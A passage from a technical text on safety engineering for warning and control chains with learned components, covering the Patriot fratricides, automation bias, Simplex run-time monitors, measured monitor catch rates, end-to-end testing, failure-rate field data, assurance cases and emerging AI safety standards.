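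The missing transponder reply counted against the aircraft twice, as one of the criteria for classifying a track as a missile and as the result of the crew's own check. British investigators thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. One fault therefore contributed to the software's error and removed the crew's main means of correcting it.

The investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had seen the wider picture of the airspace. The crew lacked that picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had also not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, although those would not have helped if the Tornado's whole transponder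 was dead. The investigators also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

The crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. Hawley writes that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War, although he had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had followed the rules. Following procedure is therefore weak evidence that a crew is checking the system's output.

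Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of this case conflict. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command centre, which accepted the report. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the people at the other sites more confident, and the centre ordered a launch.

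In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false missile track, and nobody meant to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before any engagement. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, and its seeker locked on to the jet.

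The disagreement over the order matters more for judging the officer than for judging the chain. In both versions, several crews saw a missile that did not exist. Their agreement would have been strong evidence of a real missile if their errors had been independent, but they used the same kind of radar and software, and according to Central Command they shared conclusions as they went.

Afterwards, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further shootdowns, but Hawley notes that crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask, so the rule kept the batteries out of combat. Crews now learn how to question the system's classifications. However, training did not become much longer, and similar mistakes were still occurring in tests when Hawley wrote in 2017. He does not want to abolish the automatic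 mode, because a person could not keep up with a large missile attack.

### Keeping the operator's judgment independent

One way to reduce automation bias is to have operators record a judgment before they see the aid's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional reading were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but also less likely to consult a colleague when they disagreed with it.

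Having operators record their own judgement before seeing the aid's may have only a small effect on accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 85 per cent, those who gave their own first scored about 82 per cent, and those without AI scored about 75 per cent. The difference between the first two groups was too small to distinguish them. The stronger argument for recording first is that it gives an assessor the operator's error rate without the aid, which is needed to tell how much of an aided operator's error comes from dependence. Recording first takes time, though, so a chain that allows 25 seconds may be able to do it only in exercises.

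Access to raw data also helps during live alerts, as direct sensor readings did at NORAD. McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado lists a second means of identifying aircraft among the requirements for such a system, along with enough operator control to stop an engagement already under way. Raw data can also reveal hazards that the aid misses and that an operator who sees only alerts cannot catch. The gain is modest if operators seldom look at the data. If the operator in the invented chain noticed one in five of the hazards that defeat both detectors, the chain's probability of failure would fall only from 0.0184 to about 0.0172.

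A second operator is more useful if they use a different screen and data source and don't know the first operator's answer. The team can agree in advance how to resolve disagreements between the two, so that seniority doesn't decide them.

Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. If there are ten false alerts for each real one, the response to an unconfirmed alert has to be something the crew can reasonably do eleven times, such as sending someone to look. Disruptive or irreversible steps can wait for confirmation from a separate source if there is time. The Patriot commanders attempted this when they put their launchers on standby. In Hawley's account, it failed because the order that ended the standby also released the missiles, so there was no second check.

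## Run-time monitors and fallback modes

A machine can also provide the second check. A run-time monitor watches another component during use and triggers a fallback to a simpler, safer mode when it detects trouble. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. In this design, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, runs until a simple, well-verified one has to take over. Engineers have used the idea in aircraft flight controls and spacecraft.

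### The four parts

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex design for a motor-driven arm that has to keep a rod balanced upright.

1. The monitored function is a neural network that reads the angles and speeds of the rod and arm and sets the motor's voltage.
2. The fallback is a simple formula that multiplies the same readings by fixed numbers.
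3. The monitor calculates an index from the readings every 2 milliseconds. It is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are still arriving.
4. The switching rule gives control to the fallback when the index reaches 1. The network gets control back only when the index has dropped below 0.1, which stops the two from swapping control back and forth.

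The monitor checks only whether the fallback could still rescue the rod, not whether the network's command is correct. The switching rule can therefore be no better than the engineers' knowledge of the recoverable region, a limit that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also stresses. The fallback takes over needlessly if they underestimate the region and too late if they overestimate it.

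Nesti and colleagues sampled the edge of their estimated region while varying the physical model by 5 per cent, and the fallback recovered from every point they tested. However, a single bad command could carry the rod from inside the region to a point beyond recovery, so the monitor should check the predicted next position instead of the current one. They skipped this to save computing time, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

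A fallback controller does not need all the capabilities of the learned controller. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller can be much more limited, such as one that can only brake a car.

### What a monitor is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector fails with probability 0.02, its monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures, and the fallback fails 5 per cent of the times it takes over.

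- The monitor misses the failure: 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002
- The monitor catches it but the fallback fails: 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0009
- Total: 0.0029

The monitor makes failure about seven times less likely. A perfect fallback would lower the total probability of failure only to 0.002, because it cannot help with failures that the monitor misses.

False trips add to the total failure probability. If the monitor also trips on 5 per cent of the cases that the detector would have handled correctly, the fallback takes over in another 0.049 of all cases, and its failures there add 0.00245 to the total. The total is then 0.0053, and false trips cause nearly half of it. With a false-trip rate of 35 per cent, the monitored system would fail as often as the detector alone.

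False trips can also degrade the fallback. In a warning chain, nearly all false trips happen when there is no hazard. A monitor that checks the detector once a second and wrongly trips once in 10,000 checks will do so almost nine times a day. If the fallback is a person who spends ten minutes examining the raw image each time, they will be busy 6 per cent of the time and will probably start to dismiss the trips. False trips also cause physical wear in a mechanical fallback, such as an emergency brake.

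The catch rate of 90 per cent has to hold for the inputs that the detector gets wrong. In the earlier rain example, 0.011 of the detector's 0.02 failure probability came from rain and 0.009 from dry weather. A monitor that uses the same camera might catch 90 per cent of the failures in dry weather but only 40 per cent in rain. The probability of an undetected failure is then 0.009 × 0.1 + 0.011 × 0.6 = 0.0075, almost four times the 0.002 calculated above.

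The same applies to the invented chain, where the most damaging misses are those that both detectors share, which have a probability of 0.006. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of those, and its fallback again failed 5 per cent of the time, the whole chain's probability of failure would drop from 0.0184 to 0.0134. If whatever makes both detectors miss also cut the monitor's catch rate to 40 per cent, the chain's probability of failure would drop only to 0.0162.

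A model and its monitor may share more than poor images. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as points that a safety case has to examine. Nesti and colleagues' network and fallback run on one chip, separated by software. The separation protects the fallback from a crash or cyberattack on the network's side, but a power failure would stop both.

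### An argument for a very simple fallback

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to put an upper limit on the probability that a complex system and its backup both fail, without assuming that their failures are independent. It works when the backup is simple enough that it may be free of design faults. The paper's example is the Sizewell B reactor, which either of two systems can shut down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary one is hard-wired.

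They replace the backup's failure probability with the probability that it contains any fault. The backup either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives, so this probability does not depend on whether the demand is hard. In the worst case, a faulty backup fails on every demand that defeats the primary system. Even then, the probability that both fail is no higher than the primary system's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the backup has a fault. If these are 0.001 and, say, 0.01, the limit is 0.00001.

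Assessors still have to estimate both numbers, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby add a third estimate to account for this. They leave out hardware failures, which need a separate calculation. The argument suits a fallback made of a few rules but not a learned monitor, because nobody would believe that a learned monitor is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

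### How many failures real monitors catch

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images by a strict standard. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's results.

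| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain: is the aircraft's position and angle within the planned range? | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar input: are brightness, colour and detail like those of the training images? | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Model's internal values: do they look as they did when it was right? | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

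A monitor that rejected a given share of images at random would catch about the same share of the model's errors. The first two monitors did barely better than that, and the third did about twice as well. With all three in place, the model was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

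The unfamiliar-input monitor was much better on damaged images. It rejected every image that was badly out of focus or had heavy noise, but caught only 16 per cent of errors under moderate frosted-glass blur. The monitor of internal values caught just 6 per cent of errors in the heaviest noise, probably because the noise disrupted the values it relied on.

A model can get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested ways to predict when a detector would miss a person in ordinary photographs. Three methods for spotting unfamiliar input scored between 52 and 54 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The paper's own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's misses, scored 93. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision model and treats a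 mismatch as a warning.

With the false-trip rate set at 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images this monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all images. In rain, snow and fog, detection improved less, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Running a second large model on every image also adds a delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure.

Overall scores like these can make a monitor look better than it is, because they average over settings with far more false trips than any user would accept. *RAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, allowed a false trip in only 0.5 per cent of runs. Several detectors that separated normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall caught far less at that setting.

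Uncertainty estimates, which put a range around a model's prediction, have a mixed record. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests a filter that overrides unsafe commands from a car's adaptive cruise control. Adding a margin for prediction errors raised the number of safe runs from 1,993 to 2,102 out of 2,400. In another test, a correction that widened the margins to cover about 91 per cent of the errors, up from 84 per cent, did not change safety. A statistically sound range is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is useful.

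A monitor's catch rate can also change without any change to the monitor. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm placed a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model, acting as the monitor, judged the result from a camera image. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent. But among failures in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor, the share that the monitor wrongly passed rose from 31.1 to 50.0 per cent. More of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap between the cube and the floor from the camera.

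The arm was still safer overall, because undetected failures fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of attempts. A smaller improvement could have made it less safe. If retraining cut a detector's miss rate from 0.02 to 0.01 but also cut the share of misses the monitor caught from 90 to 75 per cent, the rate of undetected misses would rise from 0.002 to 0.0025. Testers therefore have to measure the monitor again whenever developers retrain the model.

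### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Safety standards normally keep learned outputs out of the part that guarantees safety, which can make that part very cautious. In a design called Perception Simplex, a learned system drives the car, while a safety layer uses a simple lidar program to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned system misses one, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. The lidar program has no lane information, so the car may also stop for a vehicle parked beside its path.

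*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two links between the layers. The safety layer can send the learned planner the obstacle's position, so that the planner can try another route before the brakes come on. The safety layer can also use the learned system's lane detection to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane but only release the throttle for those in the next lane.

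To find out which learned outputs are admissible, Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a diagram in which arrows show what depends on what. A fault passes along each arrow with some probability:

- f1: a lane-detection fault leads to a wrong driving decision
- f2: an obstacle-detection fault does so
- f3: a lane-detection fault corrupts the safety layer

If both kinds of detection fail, the chance of a wrong decision is f1 + f2 − f1f2 without a safety layer, f1 with Perception Simplex, and f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3 with the new design. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5:

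| What has failed | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The original guarantee covers only the first row, and the new design preserves it. The safety layer may not use anything that obstacle detection depends on, such as the software that prepares the images, because one fault there could defeat both layers. Bansal and colleagues also exclude anything that depends on obstacle detection, because using it would create a loop.

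In simulation, with a missed obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 for Perception Simplex. There were no collisions, even without a safety layer, because the obstacle was not in the car's path. With a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, both Simplex designs stopped every time, while the car without a safety layer always crashed. In a separate simulator, the link to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs.

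The objection to the new link is in the last row of the table. A wrong lane estimate can now stop the car from braking for an obstacle that the learned system has also missed. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is already dangerous. That is true, but Perception Simplex would still have braked for the obstacle.

How much this matters depends on how often the two kinds of detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues call them independent because neither uses the other's output, but in their test car one network produced both from the same camera and lidar inputs. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. If they share 30 per cent of their failures, this will happen about 300 times as often. Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles,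 so their experiments could not show the effect of shared failures.

### When a safe fallback exists

Bansal and colleagues' formal version of the condition requires a set of situations in which the safety layer always has a safe action that keeps the system in the set. A reactor meets the condition fairly well, because it is safe once shut down as long as the cooling works. The balanced rod meets it only while the fallback controller keeps running. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its monitors trigger a recovery procedure instead.

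Stopping a car in traffic may not be a safe fallback. The guarantee for stationary obstacles covers only what the car might hit, so other vehicles could still hit the stopped car. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan also showed that large numbers of stopped cars can create new hazards.

Silence is the worst fallback for a warning system because the operator's screen looks the same as when there is no hazard. When a monitor trips, the system should display a message distinct from both an alert and the normal display, and someone then has to watch for the hazard by other means. Treating every trip as an alert would avoid the silence but add nine false alerts a day.

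Handing over to a person is often the easiest fallback to specify but the hardest to rely on. If the operator fails in 30 per cent of sudden handovers, the total in the first calculation rises from 0.0029 to 0.0074. The operator also takes over when the data are worst. A monitor that needs ten seconds to confirm a fault leaves the operator 15 of the 25 seconds in the invented chain. A handover counts as a fallback only if exercises show that operators who are not expecting it succeed in the time left.

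### Degraded operation or shutdown

Many systems have a choice between stopping and carrying on with less. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a robot controller with three responses. The robot works at full speed when people are far away, slows down when they come closer, and stops within a minimum distance:

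minimum distance = top speed × processing delay + 1.5 × braking distance

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a braking distance of 0.3 metres, the robot needs a safety distance of 0.85 metres. If a fault lengthened the delay to 0.5 seconds, it would need 1.45 metres, and could keep working safely if it enforced that distance. The design also has two computers, so one can maintain protection while the other restarts.

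Continued operation is reasonable if the answers to these questions are satisfactory:

- Can the remaining parts still perform the safety function under present conditions? A car that has lost one sensor may be safe in daylight but not in fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive limits that combine light, fog, rain and speed from simulated driving. Two of their published rules contradict each other at higher speeds, so engineers should check such limits before using them.
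- Does shutdown remove the danger, or only the system's ability to respond to it?
- How long will the degraded state last, and what enforces the limit?
- Do the people who rely on the system know about it?

Judged only by missed hazards, the invented chain should never shut down because one channel has failed, since it misses 4 hazards in 100 with one channel and all of them when switched off. But hazards occur once in ten years, so running permanently on one channel would mean 0.004 missed hazards a year, four times the tolerable rate. Running on one channel for a week a year adds only about 0.00004, or 4 per cent of the tolerable rate, so a repair limit of a few days would be reasonable.

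The case for shutdown is stronger if a false alert could trigger an irreversible automatic response. Designers can then disconnect the automatic response and leave the warning running.

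## Testing the whole chain and keeping the assurance case valid

Every part of a chain can pass its own test while the chain fails. Suppose a specification allows each link three seconds to deliver an image but requires the computer to discard any image more than two seconds old. The links and the computer both pass their tests, but the chain discards good images whenever a link takes more than two seconds to deliver them.

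An end-to-end test begins with a real or staged hazard and ends with the response or the lack of one. It can reveal mismatches between components and faults that appear only under load. For example, a detector that needs half a second with one aircraft in view may need six seconds with forty. It can also show how people behave. *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of INCOSE's magazine for systems engineers, cites an experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed an unreliable robot guide and ignored clearly marked exits, a problem that testing the exit signs alone would have missed.

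The same issue describes a US Army-sponsored competition in which six university teams designed a simulated chain for getting troops through a minefield. Drones searched for mines, an AI model and a human expert judged the findings, and ground robots cleared a path. The organisers supplied the mine detectors, whose training conditions did not fully match the mission. In the first phase, the AI's accuracy ranged from 56 to 96 per cent depending on location. The teams could not retrain the detectors, so they could improve the chain only by changing how it combined information and when it relied on the AI or the person. Many buyers of finished models face the same limit. Seven judges scored the teams on 12 criteria for good engineering, so the scores compare design methods and do not estimate how often troops would cross safely.

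### What whole-system results show

Driverless taxis have some of the best published results. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in a study by Waymo researchers, compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a person at the wheel with human drivers' records on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing intersection crashes with other vehicles (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent). The result covers the sensors, software and remote staff together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The data end in January 2025, eleven months before the San Francisco blackout exposed a weakness in remote support that had not shown up in those miles.

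Tests that deliberately introduce faults, such as Tian and colleagues' 2025 tests of Apollo, partly fill that gap because they measure driving violations as well as missed objects.

The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments tested software that recommends courses of action to people directing an air battle. In the third round, the Air Force reported that the best software's recommendations were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for plans that people took about 19 minutes to write. Major General Robert Claude said that in an earlier round the software had produced more plans, much faster, but that not all of them were viable. The 97 per cent describes the best of several products, so a buyer who chose one before the test should expect a lower figure. The experiments also started from a prepared scenario, so they did not test the effect of errors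 from sensors and links.

### A test plan for the invented chain

The version worth testing has two operators whose errors are only weakly related. Its calculated probability of failure is 0.0091, just within the target of 0.01. The tests fall into three groups:

| Tests | Amount | What they can support | What they cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 300 staged hazards in the usual mix of weather, 30 surprise drills for operators and 60 quiet days | Estimates of missed and false alarms in normal use | Claims about rare shared causes |
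| Injected faults | 15 faults, such as a frozen image or a wrong clock, with 10 hazards each | The chance that the chain copes once a fault is present | How often the fault occurs |
| Removal of shared services | 5 services, such as mains power and the network, off for long enough to drain the batteries | Whether the chain depends on each service | How often the service fails |

Ordinary cases take about half the effort, injected faults about a third and removal tests the rest. The 300 staged hazards run only as far as the operators' screen, because operators who saw one staged alert a day for a year would learn to expect most alerts to be real. Even with 30 drills a year and about 63 false alarms, one alert in three would require a response. In normal use, the operators would see more than 600 false alarms for each real hazard.

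If the equipment fails on 3 of the 300 staged hazards, its estimated failure probability is 0.01, with an upper limit of about 0.026 at 95 per cent confidence. The test could therefore reveal a bad chain but could not confirm a figure as low as 0.0091. To support a figure that low, the assessor still needs the calculation from the parts, and can use the end-to-end result to check its assumptions. Likewise, if the operators complete 30 drills without a failure, the upper limit on their joint probability of failure is still about 0.1.

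Fewer trials are enough for a rare fault. If the chain succeeds in all ten trials with the fault present, its failure probability in that condition could still be as high as 0.26. But if the fault is present for only 5 hazards in 1,000, it adds at most 0.0013 to the chain's overall failure probability. The assessor has to keep the groups separate. Combining 30 failures in the 150 fault tests with 3 in the 300 ordinary cases, for example, would give a failure rate of 7 per cent, which would not apply to any conditions the chain will face.

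Many tests can use recordings. Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data from their track tests together with the true positions of objects, so engineers can run each new software version on the same data without repeating the drive. They point out that data from existing fleets with older sensors can show which situations arise on the road but not how the new sensors will perform in them. Replaying a recording cannot show how an operator would react, or how other road users would respond if the new software made the car brake earlier.

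### Field data need a denominator

Field data consist of the failures that occur in use. A failure count means little without the exposure, such as the miles, hours or demands over which the failures occurred. For example, Pan and colleagues analysed California disengagements (exits from autonomous mode), of which four companies reported 479. The mileages below are calculated from the reported counts and rates, and the ranges in the last column from the reported trends and corrected standard errors.

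| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Variance compared with the Poisson model | Monthly change in rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 100,000 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

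Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times higher.

The fifth column gives the extra variation that made Waymo's apparent improvement indistinguishable from zero. A value well above 1 can mean that disengagements came in clusters, perhaps because a bad software version or a difficult route caused several at once. Pony AI's 43 disengagements carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. Pan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the value. In their view, the results support continued testing at Cruise and Pony AI but only further monitoring at Waymo. Zoox drove too few miles for a firm conclusion about its trend.

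The correction widens the range but does not explain the clusters. Changes in routes or in the mix of cars could also produce a trend. The data also omit dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupted. A more cautious test driver would raise the rate even if the car did not change. Pan and colleagues warn against adding collisions to the same count, because collisions are much rarer and more serious.

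For the invented chain, field data accumulate quickly on false alarms but hardly at all on missed hazards. Suppose the yearly number of false alarms drops from 63 to 40 after an update. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance if the alarms are independent, but it could easily be chance if flocks of birds cause them in bursts and the variance is three times as high. Five years of service would probably include no real hazard, so a record of no missed hazards would be almost no evidence that the chain detects them.

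### From failure report to repair

Engineers call the routine for learning from failures a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). It is a loop:

1. Staff report each failure with its time, conditions, severity and software version. They include failures that a redundant part covered up.
2. Engineers find the cause and check whether it could affect other parts.
3. They change the design, the training data or the procedure.
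4. They recreate the original failure to show that the change prevents it, and repeat the tests that the change affects.
5. They compare the failure rate before and after, using the exposure in each period.

In June 1980, false data got past NORAD's software trap three days after the first alert, which shows why the fourth step matters. The fifth step can take a long time. If a fault used to occur once a month, three months without it are good evidence that the repair worked. If it occurred once a year, equally good evidence takes three years. Reports that lack exposure data still help engineers classify causes, but Pan and colleagues would not calculate failure rates from them.

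### Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The top claim for the invented chain might be, "When a hazard occurs at this site within the operating domain, the probability that the chain fails to produce a response within 30 seconds is at most 1 in 100." The sub-claims divide that probability among the parts and their shared causes of failure, and the case lists the doubts about each sub-claim.

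| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor fails on at most 0.005 of hazards | Maintenance records and monthly tests | The tests may miss a dirty lens |
| Each link fails or is late on at most 0.005, and both together on 0.001 | Delay logs, a physical trace of the cables and removal tests | The telephone company may reroute a line |
| Each detector misses at most 0.02 | 1,000 staged hazards | Staged hazards may be easier than real ones |
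| The detectors miss together on at most 0.006 | Joint misses on the same 1,000 hazards | Six joint misses are compatible with a rate of up to 0.013 |
| The computer is down for at most 0.001 | Operating logs and fault tests | A long run may reveal new faults |
| Both operators fail on at most 0.0006 | Surprise drills and separate screens | Direct proof would take about 5,000 drills |

If every sub-claim is true, the total is 0.0091, which leaves 0.0009 of the 0.01 target for unidentified causes. But the joint misses alone could exceed the target, so this evidence does not yet establish the top claim, which is an acceptable conclusion for an assurance case. The site could stage more hazards, or make a narrower claim and use the chain only as an addition to its existing patrols.

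Some standards require ongoing checks of the case against field data. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, describes how UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, combines a safety case with safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when conditions differ from what the case assumes. The site could, for example, set a limit on the average age of the images. If the average exceeds that limit, the claim about the links is in doubt even if no hazard has gone unanswered.

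### What the standards ask of learned components

**Aviation.** Developers of ordinary aircraft software connect every function to a documented requirement and test it, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. This method cannot be fully applied to a learned model, because no line of code corresponds to "recognise a No Entry sign". ED-324, also called ARP6983, is the planned standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

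EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation.

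For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults, meaning departures from the specification. Werling and colleagues point out that if the specification does not mention potholes, driving too fast over one is not a malfunction. The standard also calls for engineers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a detector that will always miss something. ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies. For highly automated cars, it suggests dividing a tolerable risk for the vehicle among the components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do so.

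ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) adds guidance on training data, model design, testing and the evidence for an assurance case. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already divided the failure budget among the components. An engineer could therefore follow all three documents and still have no justified failure budget for the detector. A broader series is at an early stage. Its part on general requirements, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, was registered as a project proposal in March 2026.

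The published edition of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the first part of the new edition, completed its final vote on 13 November 2026 but was still listed as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition. It sorts AI software into technology classes. Roughly, existing safety methods are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. A learned detector would probably be class II at best.

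A 2025 draft from BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class II only in combination with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, describes the part of TS 22440 that contains those requirements. The part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. For now, engineers have a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report with the same title, which describes methods and risks but sets no requirements.

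**AMLAS** is a free method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, published in 2021 by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York. It has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it with data that the developers have not used, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the assurance case. AMLAS is the most direct guide to the detector's row in the table above, but it starts from safety requirements that the system's designers supply. The assurance case needs a separate argument for the shared misses, the operators and the whole-chain tests.

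### When evidence expires

Retraining a model or introducing a new sensor, network or screen makes evidence out of date, but each change affects different evidence.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Its misses and false alarms, the misses it shares with the other detector, and its monitor's catch rate | Sensor and link records |
| New type of sensor | Failure records, calibration, and detector results from the old images | Link records |
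| Link moved to another network | Delay logs, the cable trace, the shared-cause estimate and removal tests | Detector results on complete images |
| New alert screen | Operator drills | Equipment results as far as the screen |

A change can have effects beyond those listed in the table. A retrained detector that gives twice as many false alarms may make operators less likely to respond, so the drill results expire too, even though the operators' display is the same. Engineers can replay recordings first because this takes little effort, then repeat the affected fault tests, and finally run a smaller set of end-to-end cases. They need to keep these tests separate from the live chain, since test software caused NORAD's 1979 false attack warning.

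Some evidence goes out of date even when the system is not updated. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose an assurance case for a self-parking car that recalculates confidence in its object detector from the current light, fog and rain. An operator could use the result to see when the claim does not hold. But the calculation only covers conditions that the designers included, so a new kind of obstacle would not change the confidence.

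Cody and Beling, in the INCOSE issue, add that AI now writes requirements, code and tests. If one model gets the alert rule wrong, it may write both faulty software and a test that the software passes. Assessors should therefore record which tool produced each piece of evidence, and have a person or a different tool write the tests for the most important claims.

### Does writing the case bias its writers?

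Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The RAF's Nimrod aircraft is the strongest example. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the work suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The case left many hazards unresolved and wrongly assessed the one that probably caused the fire.

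Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep such cases. He recommended shorter ones, called "risk cases", that concentrate on the main risks and are written with the people who operate the system. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires writers to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each. The column of doubts in the table above is a simple version of this record.

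These replies answer the objection only if a doubt can change the decision. A team under pressure to deliver can fill the column with doubts it has already answered. Assessors can make this harder by fixing the pass mark before the tests, reporting every failed attempt, and paying a separate team to find hazards that defeat the chain. The new IEC 61508 also sets levels of independence for the people doing the assurance work. Independence would not have been enough in the Nimrod case, because the reviewers also assumed that the aircraft was safe.
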